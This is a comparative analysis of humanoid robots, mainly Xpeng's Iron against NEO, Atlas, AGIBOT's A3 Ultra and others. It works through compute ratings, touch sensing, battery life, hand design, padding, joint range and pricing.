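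Computing figures depend on the number format and on how many zeros a model contains. Nvidia rates the Jetson T5000, a robot computer from its Thor family, at 2,070 trillion operations per second (TOPS). That assumes 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros that the chip can skip. With 8-bit numbers and no skipping, it reaches about 517 TOPS. Iron's 2,250 TOPS is either 9% more than the T5000's figure or more than four times as much, depending on what Xpeng measured. AGIBOT has not said which Thor computer the A3 Ultra uses, so the gap between the two robots is even less certain. Heymanoid's catalogue entry *UNIT · IRON* mistakenly lists 3,000 TOPS for the 2025 version's three chips, a figure that Xpeng had given for the first Iron.

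Counts of touch points vary even more. 박지은 (2026), in *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*, described a hand from the Singapore company Sharpa with a tiny camera and more than 1,000 "tactile pixels" in each fingertip. The camera films the soft skin from inside as it deforms. Ten such fingertips would have over 10,000 pixels, almost seven times Iron's count for the whole body, but a robot with them could have no touch sensing on its arms. A maker could also count a large shoulder pad as one point or divide it into hundreds. Atlas's data sheet lists the areas with touch sensing but not the number of points, which avoids a misleading comparison.

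Running time depends on what the robot does. Atlas lasts four hours in normal use and two with heavy lifting. If NEO's 842 Wh battery lasts four hours, the robot uses an average of about 210 watts, or 7 watts per kilogram of its weight. At the same rate, the 55 kg A3 would need about 3.9 kWh for its advertised ten hours. A battery that stored 250 Wh/kg would then weigh 15 kg, over a quarter of the robot's weight. The A3 probably lasts ten hours only if it spends most of that time standing and talking. AGIBOT advertises "up to eight hours of combined operating time" for the A3 Ultra but doesn't explain what "combined" means.

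Digit 5's headline figure of 20 hours of operation for nine minutes of charging probably means that the robot works 20 hours out of 24 and charges many times in between. A single nine-minute charge is implausible because, at 7 watts per kilogram, the robot would use 18 kWh in 20 hours and need a charger of about 120 kW, as powerful as a fast charger for cars. If nine-minute charges filled the other four hours, the robot would charge after every 45 minutes of work and be available 83% of the time, almost the same as Iron's 82%.

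Lifting figures depend on how long the robot holds the load and how close to its body. For NEO, 1X gives 70 kg for a lift, 25 kg for carrying and 8 kg for one arm, though the summary above 钟's article gives 70 kg as the robot's own weight. The one-arm figures are easier to compare (5 kg for the A3 Ultra, 8 kg for NEO and 20 kg for Atlas), but they do not show whether the arm is stretched out.

### Dexterous hands and simple grippers

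NEO is the only robot in the table with about as many hand joints as Iron. The joints can help NEO handle the hundreds of objects in a home that are designed for human hands, and can help Iron use tools, which Xpeng eventually wants it to do. The two robots' hands probably work differently, however.

IT之家 reported that NEO's motors pull the fingers through artificial tendons at gear ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, compared with 100:1 or 200:1 in conventional robot hands. A motor's resistance to being pushed grows with the square of the gear ratio, so the same motor is about 100 times easier to push at 10:1 than at 100:1. Pressing on a finger moves the motor, which measures the push, so each joint of the hand can work as a force sensor in addition to the sensors in the skin.

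Joint sensing is a serious alternative to adding more touch points because it covers the whole finger, including places without skin sensors, but it cannot show exactly where the contact is. NEO's fingertip sensors measure pressure, location and sideways force, so the two methods complement each other. In 2025 Xpeng described a tiny harmonic gear in Iron's hand, a type that usually has a high gear ratio. If Iron still uses it, the robot depends more on its skin and on separate force sensors.

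1X has also published more about strength. 钟 gives a bending force of 45 newtons at the fingertip, about the weight of 4.6 kg, and torques of 2.6 newton-metres at the knuckles. Xpeng has published no equivalent figures for Iron. In demonstrations, NEO screwed in a light bulb, assembled Lego and picked grapes, but engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements or controlled them remotely. Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, made the fair objection, which applies equally to Iron, that good hands still need reliable autonomy before they can do everyday chores.

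A simpler hand is enough for many factory jobs. AGIBOT sells a gripper, the OmniPicker 3, that squeezes with 140 newtons and lasts for a million cycles. If each side presses with that force and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, the gripper can hold about 14 kg. At one grip every ten seconds, a million cycles last 347 eight-hour shifts, or a little over a year of working days. AGIBOT's OmniHand 3 Ultra-T has 22 degrees of freedom in the hand and three in the wrist. It weighs 500 grams and can hold 5 kg, but AGIBOT did not give its working life in the release. A factory that moves identical boxes would have little reason to choose the OmniHand over the gripper.

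Tesla's difficulties show how much a complicated hand can delay a robot. Lambert reported that a Tesla engineer named the hand among the hardest parts, along with custom gears whose reliability was still a concern. Musk said that fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant wear, because a robot cannot heal. Tesla plans to start Optimus in industrial jobs, where that wear begins immediately, while Xpeng can postpone much of it by starting Iron in showrooms.

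Figure has also chosen an expensive design for its new hand. Koetsier reported that the hand has more actuators than an entire robot and tracks its fingertips to within millimetres. Without an actuator count, the first claim can't be compared with Iron's 21 degrees of freedom.

### Soft bodies and hard shells

NEO's body is padded with a polymer lattice under a machine-washable cover, similar to what Xpeng calls the "flexible lattice structure" beneath Iron's synthetic skin. Both robots are meant to work within reach of people who have no training with robots.

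Padding reduces the force of a collision by giving the arm more distance to stop. Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg hits someone at 1 metre per second, carrying 1.5 joules of energy. If the surface gives way by 2 cm, the average force is 1.5 ÷ 0.02 = 75 newtons. If it gives way by 2 mm, the average force is 750 newtons. The person's flesh also gives way, so the real difference is smaller, but an arm with a thin, hard shell still needs slower movements or earlier detection to be as safe as a padded one.

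Because their weights differ, NEO releases about half as much energy as Iron in a fall from the same height, and Digit 5 about twice as much. NEO's low weight gives it by far the best starting point for safety in a home with children. Iron's weight is harder to justify in a robot that mostly talks, although the A3 Ultra is only 2 kg lighter.

A heavier robot is more stable when carrying a load. Holding a load of mass m at a distance d in front of a robot of mass M moves the combined centre of mass forward by md ÷ (M + m). For a 20 kg box held 40 cm away, the shift is 16 cm for NEO, 10 cm for Iron, 7 cm for Atlas and 5 cm for Digit 5. A foot extends perhaps 15 cm ahead of the ankle, so NEO would tip over unless it leaned back or held the box closer, while Digit 5 could stay nearly upright. This helps explain why Digit 5, a warehouse robot, weighs more than twice as much as Iron, a guide of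 about the same height.

Hard surfaces also resist dirt, water and rough handling better than soft ones. Atlas works between −20 and 40°C and has an IP67 rating, meaning it is dustproof and survives brief immersion in a metre of water. EngineAI's T800 has a magnesium-aluminium alloy exterior. Some soft robots also resist water. NEO can wash its hands, which have the stricter IP68 rating. Iron's splash protection is weaker, which is acceptable in a showroom but not in a kitchen or a car wash.

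Atlas also has an advantage in maintenance, because technicians can replace its modular parts on site and Boston Dynamics offers to train customers to do their own repairs. Such work is harder on a robot with a closed soft body. NEO's owners can remove and wash its cover, but Xpeng has announced no comparable arrangement for Iron's skin, which will need frequent cleaning if the robot shakes hundreds of hands a day.

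### Human proportions and joints that turn further

Xpeng copies the human body closely so that Iron looks familiar and can learn from recordings of people. Boston Dynamics' Atlas also has two arms and two legs, but its "fully rotational joints" can turn much further than human joints.

A waist that rotates through 180 degrees saves steps in a factory. To move a part from a shelf to a machine directly behind it, a robot with this waist can keep its feet in place, while a person, or a robot with human limits, has to turn with several small steps. If each turn on foot took two seconds longer, the rotating waist would cut a 20-second task with two turns to 16 seconds. The robot would also have fewer chances to trip.

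Such joints need a way to keep cables from twisting, such as sliding electrical contacts. They also make human recordings less useful, since no person can demonstrate a half-turn of the waist. Engineers have to find those movements through simulation or program them. Boston Dynamics operators can still guide Atlas with virtual-reality equipment, but an operator who never turns that way won't discover the robot's best movement.

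Bystanders may also misjudge how a robot will move if its torso can spin round, because they expect it to move like a person. Training and human detection can deal with this in a factory, but showroom visitors get no training. A human range of motion therefore suits Iron's first job, in showrooms, better than it suits inspection or assembly, where it mostly slows the robot down.

The robots' heights also suit their jobs. Atlas is 20 cm taller than Iron and has a stated reach of 2.3 m, probably measured from the floor, so it can take parts from high shelves. Iron is 170 cm tall, which puts its face near eye level for most adult visitors. Xpeng has not published Iron's reach.

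### Swapping and charging batteries

Atlas changes its own batteries in three minutes and works for two hours between swaps, even with heavy lifting. A used battery recharges in 1.5 hours, so one spare set per robot is enough to keep it working all day. Over 24 hours, Atlas would spend about 35 minutes on swaps, compared with more than four hours of charging for Iron.

The difference matters much more on an assembly line, where one missing robot can stop the others, than in a showroom, where few visitors will mind if another guide takes over for 20 minutes. Charging also avoids the cost of spare batteries and a swapping station, but Iron's fast charging wears the battery out faster, so a buyer may have to pay for a replacement sooner.

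Battery swapping is harder to combine with a soft, closed body. A removable battery needs a door, a latch and electrical contacts that survive thousands of changes. The opening has to keep out water, and the padding around it has to move aside. This may be one reason Xpeng talks only about charging, though it has not said that the battery is fixed.

AGIBOT's robots are a difficult comparison for Xpeng because they are meant for service work and have swappable batteries. The A3 Ultra can charge by cable, return to a charger by itself or take a fresh battery. The A3's swap takes ten seconds, although AGIBOT does not say whether a person has to do it. Even if the A3 Ultra ran for only four of its advertised eight hours in a busy hall, it could guide visitors for a morning without a break, whereas Iron would need two or three breaks.

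### Iron's price

On 3 December, 孙 reported He Xiaopeng's figure of more than 300,000 yuan for Iron, which is a minimum rather than a final price. That is in the price range of Xpeng's expensive GX car, according to 凤凰网财经's *小鹏人形机器人定价超30万元* (2026). A week earlier, Brian Gu had suggested the robot could cost close to the median price of an electric car, which Modern Robotics & A.I. took to be lower. Xpeng's cars start at roughly 120,000 to 310,000 yuan.

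NEO costs less than half as much. *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026) gives a purchase price of US$20,000, about 134,000 yuan, or a rental price of US$499 a month. Renting for 40 months would cost about as much as buying. People will control NEO remotely at first, so 1X also has to pay for labour during at least some of the robot's work. The T800 starts at 180,000 yuan for the basic configuration, which may lack parts a service robot needs. RobotShop's *CES 2026 Robotics Highlight* noted that Boston Dynamics had not revealed a price for Atlas, and the data sheet doesn't list one either.

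NEO has almost as many joints as Iron, so more complicated hardware does not explain the price gap between them. Xpeng's profit target may explain more of it. At a 50% margin, nearly four times that of the car business, Iron would cost 150,000 yuan to supply, close to NEO's retail price. He Xiaopeng has said that software could make up half of a robot's cost, compared with a tenth of a car's. If that applied to the 150,000 yuan, only 75,000 would be left for the hardware. That looks very low for such a complicated machine, so he may have counted software development in only one of the two figures.

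For a shop, wages are a more useful comparison. If a guide cost 8,000 yuan a month, 300,000 yuan would pay for a little over three years of work. Iron can work longer hours than a guide, but the price does not include software subscriptions or repairs, and a battery may wear out within that time. The comparison also holds only if Iron replaces a person. If it attracts visitors while staff still do the selling, it is closer to an advertising expense.

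Xpeng expects good profits within a year of starting mass production, and He Xiaopeng predicts that robots could earn more than cars within three to five years. Both forecasts depend on businesses paying more for Iron than for rivals such as NEO. The A3 Ultra's price would be the best test of that premium, but AGIBOT has not published it.

### Where Iron leads and where it trails

Iron's listed touch sensing covers more of its body than that of the other robots. The A3 has touch sensing on its shoulders, and Atlas has it in the fingers and palms. Only Xpeng also lists the legs and feet. This coverage suits a robot that strangers may bump into from any side, but it does not show whether Iron can feel a grape slipping as well as NEO does.

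Iron also has the highest published computing figure in the table, though only one rival names its processor. It has one more joint in total than NEO, which is too small a difference to matter. Its lead is slightly larger without hands, at 34 degrees of freedom, and Xpeng uses several of these for the human-like walk that makes the robot attractive in a showroom.

Atlas is better protected from weather than Iron and spends more time working, while NEO is cheaper and lighter. The A3 Ultra may sense its surroundings better than Iron, because it has a 3D lidar, depth cameras, fisheye cameras and a stereo pair, while Iron relies on four cameras and one ultrasonic sensor. Lidar and many depth cameras project their own light, so they detect plain walls better than an ordinary stereo pair does, though they can still fail to detect glass. The A3 Ultra's satellite positioning would help outdoors,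 but Iron couldn't work there in the rain even with it. The A3 Ultra's radio positioning needs equipment in the building.

The robots' strength can't be compared from the published figures. AGIBOT gives the A3 a power-to-weight ratio of 0.218 kilowatts per kilogram, which would come to 12 kilowatts for the whole robot. EngineAI gives the T800 a peak joint torque of 450 newton-metres. Both are peak values, which are a poor measure of sustained work, but Xpeng has published neither kind of figure for Iron, nor a payload. This omission matters little if the robot will work as a guide, but a lot if it will fetch boxes.

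Xpeng clearly has less experience than AGIBOT, which had built 15,000 robots of all types by June 2026, before Xpeng's production line delivered its first Iron. In July, more than 30 AGIBOT robots guided visitors and answered questions at an AI conference in Shanghai, a job much like the one Iron did at the Guangzhou Auto Show in November. AGIBOT also has projects with a railway company in Guangzhou and a tourism group in Sichuan. Figure had built 1,000 Figure 03 robots by November, at a tenth of the cost of the previous model, Koetsier reported.

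Lambert still judged Xpeng and Boston Dynamics to be at least as far along as Tesla, which is reasonable because Tesla has not yet shown its new robot. Tesla's planned factory is far larger, with a line meant to build a million robots a year, but Musk expects it to take at least a year to reach that rate.

Almost none of these companies publish data on how well their humanoids work. AGIBOT comes closest, with figures from a factory in Nanchang where its G2 robots load and unload tablets for inspection. The robots handled about 3,000 units per shift, ran for more than 64 hours in total and lost less than 4% of the time to stoppages. But the G2 moves on wheels, so these figures can't show whether an A3 Ultra would stay upright longer than Iron.
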